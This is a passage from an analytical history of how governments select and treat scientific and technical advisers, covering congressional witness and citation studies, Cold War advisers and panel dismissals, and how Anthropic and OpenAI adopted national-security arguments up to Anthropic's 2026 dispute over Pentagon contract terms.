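In these cases the individuals fared better than the institutions. Garwin went on to advise governments of both parties for decades. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* reports that he was chairing the State Department's arms-control advisory board when the George W. Bush administration dismissed all of its members in 2001. He remained a member of JASON, and Bush gave him the National Medal of Science in 2003. Drell later sat on President Clinton's intelligence advisory board. Herbert York, who had also testified against missile defence, led the American delegation at the test-ban talks under President Carter.

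These are again famous men, with the advantages that protected Rabi and DuBridge after 1949. The 200 people who worked at the Office of Technology Assessment lost their jobs regardless of what they had written. Committees also often close for reasons unrelated to dissent, so a fair comparison would need the survival rate of those that did not contradict their sponsors. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that a scientist can take a reputation to another agency, a university or the next administration, whereas a committee usually depends on one charter or one line in a budget.

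An institution also bears the consequences of its members' actions. When one of Nixon's advisers testified as a private citizen, newspapers treated his testimony as the committee's. He could become better known and find other patrons, but the colleagues who had kept quiet lost their committee too. Members therefore have a reason to police one another, which would make a committee more timid than its individual members, even if its patron never complained.

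The explanation that having several patrons protects an advisory body fits the outcomes well. JASON worked for many agencies and survived the loss of its main contract twice, while the President's Science Advisory Committee served only the president. The Office of Technology Assessment is harder to explain, because it served dozens of congressional committees run by both parties. But those committees all drew on the same appropriation, and none could fund the office on its own once the leadership had decided to close it. JASON survived because a second agency had its own money and a use for the work.

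Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the number of patrons from other differences between the bodies. JASON was cheap and discreet, and few other groups with the same clearances could have done its studies, so being hard to replace may explain its rescues equally well. Survival also required someone who wanted to keep the body. Members of Congress and officials protested on JASON's behalf in 2002 and 2019, but in 1973 Congress could have saved the Office of Science and Technology and let it go almost without comment.

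An adviser who answers to a second patron can also lose access to the first. Congress re-created the White House science office by statute under Ford, which let it call the office's director to testify. Allan Bromley, science adviser to the first President Bush, suspected that the President's closest aides kept him out of their circle because he might have to repeat to Congress anything he heard there.

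## Statistical and experimental studies of access and agreement

Congress is the easiest patron to study in bulk because its committees publish the names of their witnesses. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You (2023) collected the names and employers of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types, including federal officials, trade associations, and a single type for universities and think tanks. They then compared about 31,000 House hearings on legislation to see when committees called a different mix of types.

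### Whom Congress invites

Ban and colleagues first compared years when the president's party controlled the House with years when his opponents did. Under his opponents, the share of witnesses who were federal officials was 2.6 percentage points lower, against an average of about 35 per cent. The share from universities and think tanks was about 2 points higher, a rise of a fifth on their average of 9.3 per cent. The officials' share fell more on subjects the president had stressed in his State of the Union addresses. The regression results in *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed?* imply a drop of about 2.9 points on those subjects and 1.3 on the rest.

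This looks like selection, since a House run by the president's opponents turns away from people who answer to him and finds expertise elsewhere. The selection is mild, however, and officials remained the largest group of witnesses throughout. The data also cover witnesses' employers rather than their opinions, which Ban and colleagues could not measure reliably for so many people, and they warn that organisations of the same type differ widely in ideology. A witness list also doesn't reflect one patron's choices, because since 1970 House and Senate rules have let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing.

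Party control of the House mattered more for interest groups than for experts. Under a Democratic majority, trade associations' share of witnesses fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a fifth of their average share, and labour unions' share rose by 0.3 points. Researchers' share rose by 1.4 points, but Ban and colleagues did not count this as an effect because the estimate was too uncertain.

Another of their comparisons bears more directly on the claim about access. At hearings on a particular bill, the share of witnesses who were federal officials was 7.6 points lower than at hearings without a bill, and the share who were researchers was 1.9 points lower. Ban and colleagues attribute this to chairmen wanting analysis while they are still exploring a subject, then wanting to hear from the affected groups once they have a bill to defend. If so, experts are most likely to be heard before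 the patron has taken a position, which fits the history of missile defence. But hearings on a bill also had about two more witnesses on average, so the number of researchers testifying may hardly have changed.

Experts can also lose access when nobody objects to their views. After Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the two House committees that had relied on it most called fewer researchers as witnesses. Compared with other committees, researchers' share of witnesses fell by 4.6 percentage points in the first two-year Congress affected, and by 1.7 and 3.7 points in the next two, from a starting average of 7.3 per cent. Ban and colleagues think the office's staff had helped the committees find outside experts and make sense of their disagreements. Two committees are too few for a firm estimate, but the explanation is plausible, and a historian could easily mistake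 this kind of lost access for the selection of advisers by their views.

An invitation does not guarantee that legislators will listen closely either. *Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference paper by Ban, Park and You, examined how members questioned researchers between 1997 and 2018. Members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned researchers, especially those from think tanks and on polarised subjects. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis.

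### Which science the parties cite

A committee can also choose among experts by choosing what to read. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee documents, mostly reports, hearing transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as documents from Republican-controlled ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science 196 more times, on average, in the following two-year term. The second comparison is more convincing because it compares each committee with its own past record.

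The parties also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides, whereas Furnas and colleagues calculated that 12 to 13 per cent would have done so if party had made no difference. Most papers were cited only once, so they could not have been cited by both parties. Among papers that congressional committees cited at least twice, both parties cited 31 per cent, compared with an expected 59 per cent.

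Different agendas explain some of this, but probably not all. Furnas and colleagues matched documents with nearly identical titles and still found much less overlap in citations than they expected. In one pair, on the minimum wage, a left-leaning think tank cited work on who gains and loses from it, while a right-leaning one cited work on lost jobs. Only one of the 62 papers cited appeared in both documents.

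If politicians wanted evidence only to find out what was true, two parties working on the same question would share more of it. The limited overlap supports the weak form of the claim, though only for papers. Citations don't show who advises politicians, since a scientist can be cited in a committee report without ever speaking to a politician, or advise one every week without being cited. Furnas and colleagues also point out that American scientists are mostly Democrats and may choose subjects that interest Democratic politicians. The pattern would then reflect shared beliefs rather than selection by politicians.

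The pattern also varies by subject. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, which describes a 2026 follow-up study, quotes Furnas as saying that the parties have different goals for tax policy but cite some of the same economists. Those economists are useful to both parties, presumably because each needs to know how much a tax would raise.

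### Hawks and doves in Cold War meetings

Hearings and reports are aimed at a public audience. The largest collection of advice given in private comes from the political scientists Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub, who gathered transcripts of 2,685 American foreign-policy meetings held between 1947 and 1988, including all the available records of the National Security Council. They used the career histories of 1,134 participants to estimate how hawkish each was, meaning how ready to favour the use of force.

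More hawkish groups of advisers tended to precede more aggressive decisions, even after the four researchers had allowed for several ways a president might have picked a group to suit his plans. They also found that a president's own hawkishness did not simply determine whom he appointed or who attended. Both results count against the idea that presidents choose advisers who think just as they do and then hear their own opinions back, and they are among the few statistical signs that advisers have influence as well as access.

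Leaders also design the decision-making process to regulate how much influence advisers have, as Jost, Kertzer and colleagues point out in *The Role of Advisors* (2025). President Johnson could not dismiss his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, but he shut him out of deliberations on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. George Ball, who also opposed the war, continued to attend. This difference between the two men would appear in a list of who attended meetings but not in a list of appointments.

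The measure of hawkishness is rough for this question because it describes a general disposition, and two hawks can disagree completely about a particular bomber. Few of the participants were scientists. The main comparison is between advisers and decisions, so it cannot show what happened to dissenters afterwards.

Researchers could, however, use the transcripts to test Myers's point that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation carries extra weight. If he was right, meetings at which a known hawk argued for restraint should have ended in restraint more often than meetings at which only doves argued for it. The researchers would have to compare meetings about similar crises, since hawks probably argue for restraint mainly when the case for it is obvious.

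### Replacing a whole panel

Since 2017 the US government has replaced the members of scientific panels in bulk several times. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees, arguing that the money compromised them. He did not apply the rule to people with industry funding, and a federal court struck the policy down in 2020. In 2021 a Democratic successor, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of the agency's two main scientific panels, more than 40 people, and said he was restoring their balance. The second Trump administration dismissed Regan's appointees in January 2025.

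In the most drastic case, on 9 June 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends how Americans should use vaccines. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had publicly criticised Covid vaccines or the official response to the pandemic. Kennedy accused the old committee of conflicts of interest. His department also gave the reason that the previous administration had appointed all 17 members and the new one could not otherwise have chosen a majority until 2028. In December 2025 the new committee voted to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine at birth.

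This was almost certainly selection. Kennedy had well-known views on vaccines, the old committee did not share them, and he chose people closer to his own position. But all 17 members lost their seats together, regardless of what they had said or how they had voted, so nobody can use the case to estimate how dissent affects an individual adviser's chance of keeping a seat. The same is true of Regan's dismissals. Both officials removed advisers whom an opposing administration had picked, without waiting to see which ones would disagree.

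Later events give some support to the forecast that a stacked panel would lose its credibility. During 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics published vaccine recommendations that differed from the government's, and California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own. After Kennedy gained a committee that agreed with him, some of the doctors and states that used to follow its advice stopped doing so.

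### Personal ties and money

The most cited study on the value of access concerns lobbyists and barely addresses agreement. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) looked at lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator, and compared the fees they brought in before and after that senator left office. Their revenue fell immediately by 24 per cent and stayed down. LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* gives the average loss as $177,000, and reports a larger effect where the departing member had served on a committee that controls taxes or spending.

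This comparison is strong because the lobbyist stays the same. He knows as much about the tax code the day after the senator leaves as he did the day before, so his expertise can't explain the fall. A general slump in his career can't easily explain it either, because the drop also appears when senators left unexpectedly, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010).

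The 24 per cent fall in revenue does not measure what lobbyists lose by disagreeing with a politician. As far as the study records, none of these lobbyists had disagreed with anyone, and they lost revenue because a senator they knew had left. Part of the loss may have come from losing a like-minded listener, since people tend to work for senators whose politics they share, but the comparison cannot separate that from the loss of a friend or of someone who returned their calls. Revenue is also only an indirect measure of access, because it reflects what clients thought a connection was worth, and they may have been wrong.

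This result is a reason for caution in interpreting careers like Rabi's and Oppenheimer's. If a lobbyist loses a quarter of his business when his patron changes, even without a quarrel, then changes of patron probably also explain some of the rise and fall of scientific advisers.

### Agreement in the laboratory

An experiment on whether people reward agreement for its own sake has to remove friendship, money and useful information as motives. *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) came close to doing so with 500 students in Lyon, 125 as managers and 375 as workers. Everyone first rated a painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and a proposal to legalise illegal immigrants on a scale from 1 to 100. In each round a manager met three workers, who each answered two general-knowledge questions. The manager could look up their scores and their opinions on one of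 the four topics, and then gave one worker 10 points and the others 5. The manager's own pay was fixed, and the groups changed after every round, so nobody could form friendships or trade favours.

Robin and colleagues ran three versions of the game. In the first, workers could not change their opinions. In the second, they learned the manager's opinion and could revise their own before the manager saw it. In the third, they could also revise, but a random draw decided who got the 10 points.

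| | Opinions fixed | Opinions open to revision | Revision allowed, pay random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a worker who differed from the manager moved closer | Not possible | 57% | 32% |
| Gain in the chance of high pay from the best score | 32 points | 35 points | None |
| Gain in the chance of high pay from the closest opinion | 22 points | 10 points | None |

The managers clearly rewarded agreement. Calvert's reason for preferring an ally does not apply here, because a worker's taste in painting does not indicate his general knowledge, and the manager could see his score anyway. Prendergast's explanation, in which a boss uses agreement to judge effort, does not apply either, so some of the managers simply favoured people who thought as they did.

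Managers did, however, value agreement less once workers could fake it. Its value fell by more than half, from 22 points to 10. Workers still faked it, and about a third moved towards the manager's opinion even when they had nothing to gain. This suggests that some advisers would adapt by drifting towards their patron's opinion even if the patron never punished anybody.

The managers also differed a great deal from one another. Of the 71 whom Robin and colleagues could classify, 20 rewarded only good scores, 22 rewarded both scores and agreement, 10 rewarded only agreement, and 15 showed no pattern. The remaining four penalised good scores or agreement. Fewer than half rewarded agreement, although doing so cost them nothing. When Robin and colleagues tied managers' pay to the workers' results, scores counted for more, but agreement still helped. Charging workers a single point to change their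 opinion reduced flattery more than this did, raising the share who kept their opinion from 37 to 64 per cent.

Students handing out a few points are in a very different position from a defence secretary choosing a scientific board. The workers did not advise the managers or ever tell them that a decision was wrong. The experiment therefore isolates a preference for agreement, which an official may also have, but it does not show how strong that preference would be when a bad choice of adviser could lose a war.

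Some evidence comes from real appointments in business. Robin and colleagues cite a study by Westphal and Stern (2006), which used survey data from large American companies and found that managers could make up for a lack of elite credentials by ingratiating themselves with their superiors, especially chief executives. Managers who did so were more likely to get board seats. There are other possible explanations, since an ambitious manager may flatter more and also work harder to be noticed. Flattery also covers more than agreement, because a manager can praise the chief executive's judgement and still argue with him about a merger.

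### Following advisers before and after they dissent

None of these researchers followed the same technical advisers before and after they disagreed with a patron. Ban and colleagues knew where witnesses worked but not what they thought. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues followed individuals over time, but through a change of patron. Robin and colleagues measured agreement directly, but among students. *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Jost 2025), a review of recent research on officials and advisers, identifies the criteria by which leaders select them as one of the two main dimensions that determine their influence. Arguments about the value of scientists' access to government depend on how dissent affects their later selection, which these studies do not estimate.

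The data for a reasonable test probably exist. Members of the Food and Drug Administration's advisory panels vote publicly on new drugs, and before they meet the agency publishes its own analysis, which often shows whether it favors approval. A researcher could check whether the agency reappointed members who voted against its apparent view, or invited them back, less often than colleagues who joined the same panel at the same time and voted with it. The comparison would have to account for differences in expertise and for members who wanted to leave.

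Such a study would need more people than any case in this history includes. Suppose an agency reappoints 80 per cent of members who agree with it and 60 per cent of those who do not. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 80 members in each group. If the true rates were 80 and 70 per cent, the researcher would need about 290 in each. A study of the eight scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb could have detected only a very large penalty for disagreeing.

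Drug panel votes are a mild form of dissent because the agency has asked for them. The Cold War transcripts are more promising for studying private arguments over policy. A researcher could identify each time an adviser opposed what the president was known to want, then compare the adviser's meeting attendance over the following year with that of colleagues of the same rank who had gone along. This comparison would detect a case like Humphrey's.

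Neither source would reveal the objections that advisers kept to themselves. Researchers might find these by adapting the Lyon experiment, in which Robin and colleagues wrote down each worker's opinion before he learned the manager's. An agency could ask its advisers for sealed written opinions before it briefed them on its plans, and let a researcher compare those with what they later said in meetings. The agency would have to promise never to read the sealed opinions itself, and the advisers would have to believe that promise.

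## How safety-focused AI developers took up national-security arguments

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had both warned that advanced AI could be disastrous. By the middle of 2025, both were selling it to the Pentagon and describing its development as a contest with China. A sceptic would say that they adopted the government's language to gain access. AI developers publish much of the advice they give the US government, so anyone can partly test this claim by comparing what the two companies said before and after they had defence contracts. Companies are an awkward kind of adviser, though, because a government can want their products and ignore their advice.

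### Anthropic from 2023 to 2025

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was already making a national-security argument in July 2023, when the company had no publicly known defence business. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that if Americans gave up AI, they would hand its power to adversaries. He recommended that the United States keep its lead by securing the whole supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models. He also recommended requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, starting with tests for risks like biological weapons. He warned that such strict standards might cause a "substantial slowdown in AI development", but said this might be necessary. The two proposals depended on each other, because securing the supply chain would give the country enough time to regulate its own companies without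 losing its lead.

Eleven months later Anthropic began offering its Claude models through Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence agencies. It wrote exceptions to its usage policy so that selected agencies could analyse foreign intelligence, but kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay proposing that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in AI and slow their adversaries' access to chips. The next month Anthropic and Palantir, a defence software company, announced that intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude on Palantir's system for classified work.

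All of this happened under President Biden. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order that made "global dominance" in AI official policy, and the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied in March that it strongly supported the effort to strengthen America's "dominance and leadership". In June, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced versions of Claude that "refuse less" when handling classified information. In July the company announced a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

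In August, Anthropic (2025) named an eleven-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. It included a former acting defence secretary, a former deputy director of the CIA, two former heads of the nuclear weapons agency and a former senator from each party. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, saw this as a way to secure the company's place in the defence market. The council reverses the usual arrangement, since the company chose the advisers and they bring it connections to the government. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists lost revenue when a senator they knew left office, so a supplier has good reason to recruit from both parties.

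Anthropic also kept adjusting its rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in October, from one unnamed source, that Anthropic planned to let agencies use Claude for cyber operations with a human in the loop, for recommendations as well as analysis on foreign intelligence, and for producing war games and training material. The company didn't respond to Axios. As of March 2026, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) still let the company judge whether the limits in a government contract were adequate. A dispute over that kind of judgement led Anthropic to refuse Pentagon terms in 2026.

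### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. It said it was already working on software security with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had dropped JASON in 2002. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defences against drones. The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, a month before it awarded one to Anthropic.

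OpenAI's main term for its side of the contest was "democratic AI". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian states. The company's Economic Blueprint, which AGORA's *AI in America* summarises, made a similar case a week before Trump took office. OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan, signed by its vice president for global affairs, Chris Lehane (Lehane 2025), opened with Trump's sentence about global dominance. It defined democratic AI by three principles: a free market, freedom for developers and users who follow common-sense safety standards, and no government use of AI to control citizens or coerce other states, a limit that would also apply to the US government.

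OpenAI's position on regulation changed much more than its position on China. In May 2023 Altman proposed to senators that a new agency license the most powerful models. Fortune (2025) contrasted his earlier calls for regulation with OpenAI's request in March 2025 for protection from state laws. Lehane wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would exempt companies from state rules on the security of frontier models. He counted 781 state AI bills that year. He again cited China, arguing that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which would help China catch up.

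### Did belief or access come first?

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Told Congress that the United States should lead in AI | July 2023 | May 2023 |
| Loosened its usage rules for intelligence or military work | June 2024 | January 2024 |
| Announced a partnership with a defence company | November 2024 | December 2024 |
| Received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million | July 2025 | June 2025 |

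Both companies argued for American leadership about two years before their Pentagon contracts, so the contracts can't have led them to make the argument. The hope of winning contracts could have, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. The companies also had other access to government by the summer of 2023. The White House had invited both chief executives to a meeting in May, and Amodei told the senators that his company had recently briefed officials on biological risks.

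Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, nine months before Amodei's testimony, so the government did not get the idea of holding China back from the companies. Officials may have persuaded the companies, or both may have reached the same view from watching China's progress. OpenAI had taken a different position in its 2018 charter, where it warned against a competitive race that left too little time for safety and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable AI first. By 2023 OpenAI had acquired investors and a very popular product, and relations between the United States and China had worsened, so any change in its view could have had several causes.

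Adaptation is easier to see in the companies' vocabulary. Amodei's "lead" of 2023 had become "dominance" by March 2025, the word used in Trump's order, and OpenAI quoted the order in its submission. The requests also became milder. In 2023 Amodei wanted every new model to pass tests before release. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the government to build the capacity to test models, and to require developers to test theirs if there was evidence of critical national-security risks. In the same document, Anthropic predicted that AI could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or 2027, so it was asking for less when, by its own account, the danger was closer.

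Anthropic began to soften before Trump returned to office, so his return does not fully explain the change. In a July 2024 letter, it asked California's legislators to weaken a safety bill, SB 1047, so that the state could penalise developers only after a disaster or when one was imminent. Commercial caution or a real change of mind could explain both that letter and what Anthropic did later. After Trump published his AI plan in July 2025, Anthropic called for mandatory reporting on safety tests and said it would have liked the plan to do more about such reporting.

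The Pentagon's choice of suppliers also counts against the simple explanation that the government selected developers who agreed with it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each received a contract worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon office that awarded the contracts, said they were meant to speed up the department's use of advanced AI. The four companies disagreed about safety rules, so the office seems to have cared more about having several suppliers of a scarce product than about agreement, at least in 2025.

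### Serving, redirecting and opposing the government's aims

AI developers can use national-security arguments to offer help with something officials already want. They can also use them to turn the government's aim towards safety, by giving officials a security reason to test models or guard them from theft, or to oppose a policy by arguing that it defeats the government's own purpose. Anthropic's submission of March 2025 did all three.

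| Anthropic's request, March 2025 | Use of the argument | What the government had done by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, with faster permits | Serves | Backed faster permits in the Action Plan |
| Give federal employees AI tools wherever they process data | Serves | Made wider adoption official policy and bought from several developers |
| Keep the AI Safety Institute and test models for national-security risks | Redirects | Renamed the institute and kept the testing |
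| Share intelligence on threats with AI laboratories and improve their security | Redirects | Proposed a centre for sharing information on threats |
| Ban exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Opposes | Restricted the chip in April 2025, then reversed itself in July |
| Tighten Biden's rule on chip exports to other countries | Opposes | Scrapped the rule in May 2025 |

The government was most receptive where Anthropic offered to serve its aims, but that is poor evidence of influence. Trump had made energy a priority on his first day in office, as Anthropic pointed out, and had asked for the submissions because he wanted AI adopted quickly. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own. The board member who recommended 200 interceptors could also have said that the ministry's plans reflected that advice, although the ministry already meant to buy them.

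Testing is a better indicator of influence, because officials could have abandoned it. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Yet the American centre kept evaluating models for dangers such as biological weapons, and the Action Plan endorsed this work along with research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

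Anthropic had asked the government to preserve the institute, and OpenAI had suggested "reimagining" it. The outcome fits both requests, but some officials had their own reasons for wanting the testing, so it is unclear how much the two companies contributed to saving the institute. A security argument probably helped, because it gave an administration hostile to talk of AI safety a reason to keep the staff who did the work. It did much less to protect work on social harms, which had no obvious military use.

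OpenAI used national-security arguments to request exemption from state laws, which shows that these arguments can also be used against regulation. The request served Trump's aim of removing obstacles to AI companies, and the exemption would have relieved OpenAI of duties it might otherwise have had. But Lehane's submission for OpenAI proposed federal testing sites and classified briefings on threats, so it also tried to redirect the government's efforts.

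### The disagreement over chip exports

Anthropic and the Trump administration at first agreed on chip export controls, which later became their longest-running disagreement. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to some American ones at lower cost. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made the controls "even more existentially important". He wrote that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might keep a lead that AI's own contributions to research would then make durable. Lutnick, awaiting confirmation as commerce secretary, suggested stronger export controls the same week, according to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*. Officials restricted the H20 chip in April and reversed the decision in July, though Anthropic's argument had hardly changed since January.

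Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall within the earlier export limits. It is slower than Nvidia's H100 at the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. It is much better at generating text, which matters in later training, when a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from those that succeed. How fast a chip generates text depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data in and out of memory. In July, Anthropic conceded that Huawei's chips had more raw computing power than the H20, but said that no Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth and that Huawei was struggling to make enough chips.

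Supporters of the sales also claimed to be protecting American dominance. Lutnick said that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued that a ban would give Huawei a protected market and the income to improve its chips. Anthropic's head of national security responded to these arguments before a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He argued that Beijing would accept other countries' dependence on Chinese technology but not China's dependence on American technology. It would buy American chips only until it could replace them, as it had done with telecommunications equipment. He estimated that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that their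 output was perhaps a hundred times as large.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether selling chips slows China's chip industry more than it speeds up China's AI. If Beijing will support Huawei regardless of which chips China can import, the sales gain the United States very little besides revenue. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, which supports Chhabra's view of Beijing's intentions but also suggests that allowing sales might send fewer chips to China than he feared.

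Chhabra framed his case to appeal to the administration. He had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, but told the senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough. He praised Trump's first term for restricting chip-making equipment, used Trump's new name for the Pentagon, the Department of War, and credited the administration with keeping Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips from China. He urged it to refuse sales to China of the H200, a chip considerably more powerful than the H20. Six days later Trump announced that he would allow them, with the government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department issued rules for the sales in January 2026, and Amodei told an audience at Davos that the policy was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

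Anthropic had more success in the Senate. Two days after Chhabra's hearing, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Pete Ricketts, and its senior Democrat, Chris Coons, introduced a bill to block such sales for 30 months. They had probably wanted to do this already, so the testimony may have supported their position more than it persuaded them.

The campaign is also some evidence that Anthropic was sincere. In September 2025 the company stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, giving up revenue that its rivals could still earn. In November Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two weeks later Chhabra argued against sales that Nvidia badly wanted. However, chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company had commercial reasons both to support and to oppose them.

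By Primack and von Hippel's rule, Anthropic was likely to face trouble because it opposed the policy before Congress and in the press. But at the end of January 2026, six months after it first objected to the reversal on the H20, Anthropic still had its Pentagon agreement. The Pentagon did not decide chip policy, though, and had its own reasons to want Claude.

### David Sacks and regulatory capture

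The administration noticed Anthropic's dissent. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI systems that their makers do not fully understand. Sacks responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and said it was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture usually means an industry controls the agency meant to regulate it, but Sacks was accusing Anthropic of frightening legislators into passing rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

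In a reply published a week later, Amodei wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also said that SB 53, California's new AI transparency law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted businesses with annual revenue below $500 million. This slightly overstated the exemption, because the law excuses smaller companies only from its heaviest duties. A smaller company that trained a very large model would still have to publish a report on it and tell the state about serious incidents. Few start-ups can afford to train such a model, so he still had a good answer to the charge about start-ups.

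The charge is no stronger when applied to Anthropic's large rivals, because OpenAI and Google had already published their own safety frameworks. It better fits a proposal Chhabra made in December, when he asked Congress and the administration to consider an industry-wide restriction on Chinese companies' access to frontier models. By his account, only Anthropic had adopted such a limit. A law requiring it might well protect national security, but it would also stop competitors from taking the business Anthropic had given up. Anthropic's reasons could still be true even though it would gain from the rule, but an official would be right to look for evidence from someone who would not.

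Anthropic kept its contract after Sacks's attack, but Amodei's reply shows how criticism from a patron can change an adviser's emphasis. He listed the points on which Anthropic and the administration agreed, including the Pentagon agreement and most of the Action Plan, and wrote that both wanted the same thing for America. He also defended the company's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the disagreement that had prompted the quarrel.

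### Whether talk of a race rules out slowing down

Some people who worry about AI safety object to using national-security arguments at all. A company that has spent years warning that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe will struggle to ask for a pause, because any delay at home looks like a step towards that victory. Talk of American dominance may also push China to go faster. In response to Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, a writer at 404 Media said that, if forced to choose, an American AI dystopia might be preferable to a Chinese one, but "those aren't really the only choices available to us". Arguing about which country will win leaves out other options, such as an agreement between them to limit the technology.

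The best reply, found in Amodei's 2023 testimony, is that a lead gives developers time to be cautious. Suppose, with invented figures, that American developers are 12 months ahead and that proper safety testing would delay them by 8. They could do the testing and still be 4 months ahead. If chip sales cut the lead to 6 months, the same testing would put them 2 months behind, and a government afraid of losing would cancel it. Amodei returned to this idea in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

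The reply works only if somebody is willing to give up some of the lead. Between those two statements, Anthropic mostly asked the government to widen it. The March 2025 submission proposed export controls to "widen the U.S. AI lead", and Chhabra wanted the lead to be as large as possible. Neither specified how many months of it the country should be ready to give up for safety, or who would decide. An official who had heard only those arguments could reasonably conclude that every month was worth keeping. Anthropic would have to overcome that impression when it later advised a slower pace while trying to keep its White House access.

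## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that its AI suppliers must let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Two federal courts have explained the dispute differently. A judge in California found that officials had punished a critic, while an appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon had excluded a supplier whose product it could not rely on.

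### The demand and the deadline

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations, but it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and entered the 2025 agreement with the company.

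In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

The law permits some uses of AI that Anthropic would not. For example, officials can legally buy records of Americans' movements from commercial data brokers, and an AI model could combine them into profiles of millions of people. Anthropic argued that Congress had not written existing law with that ability in mind. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not forbid autonomous weapons, and Anthropic thought Claude too unreliable to run them. According to Fox News, the Pentagon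 spokesman Sean Parnell said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operated without human involvement. The dispute was therefore less about what the Pentagon planned to do than about who could forbid such uses.

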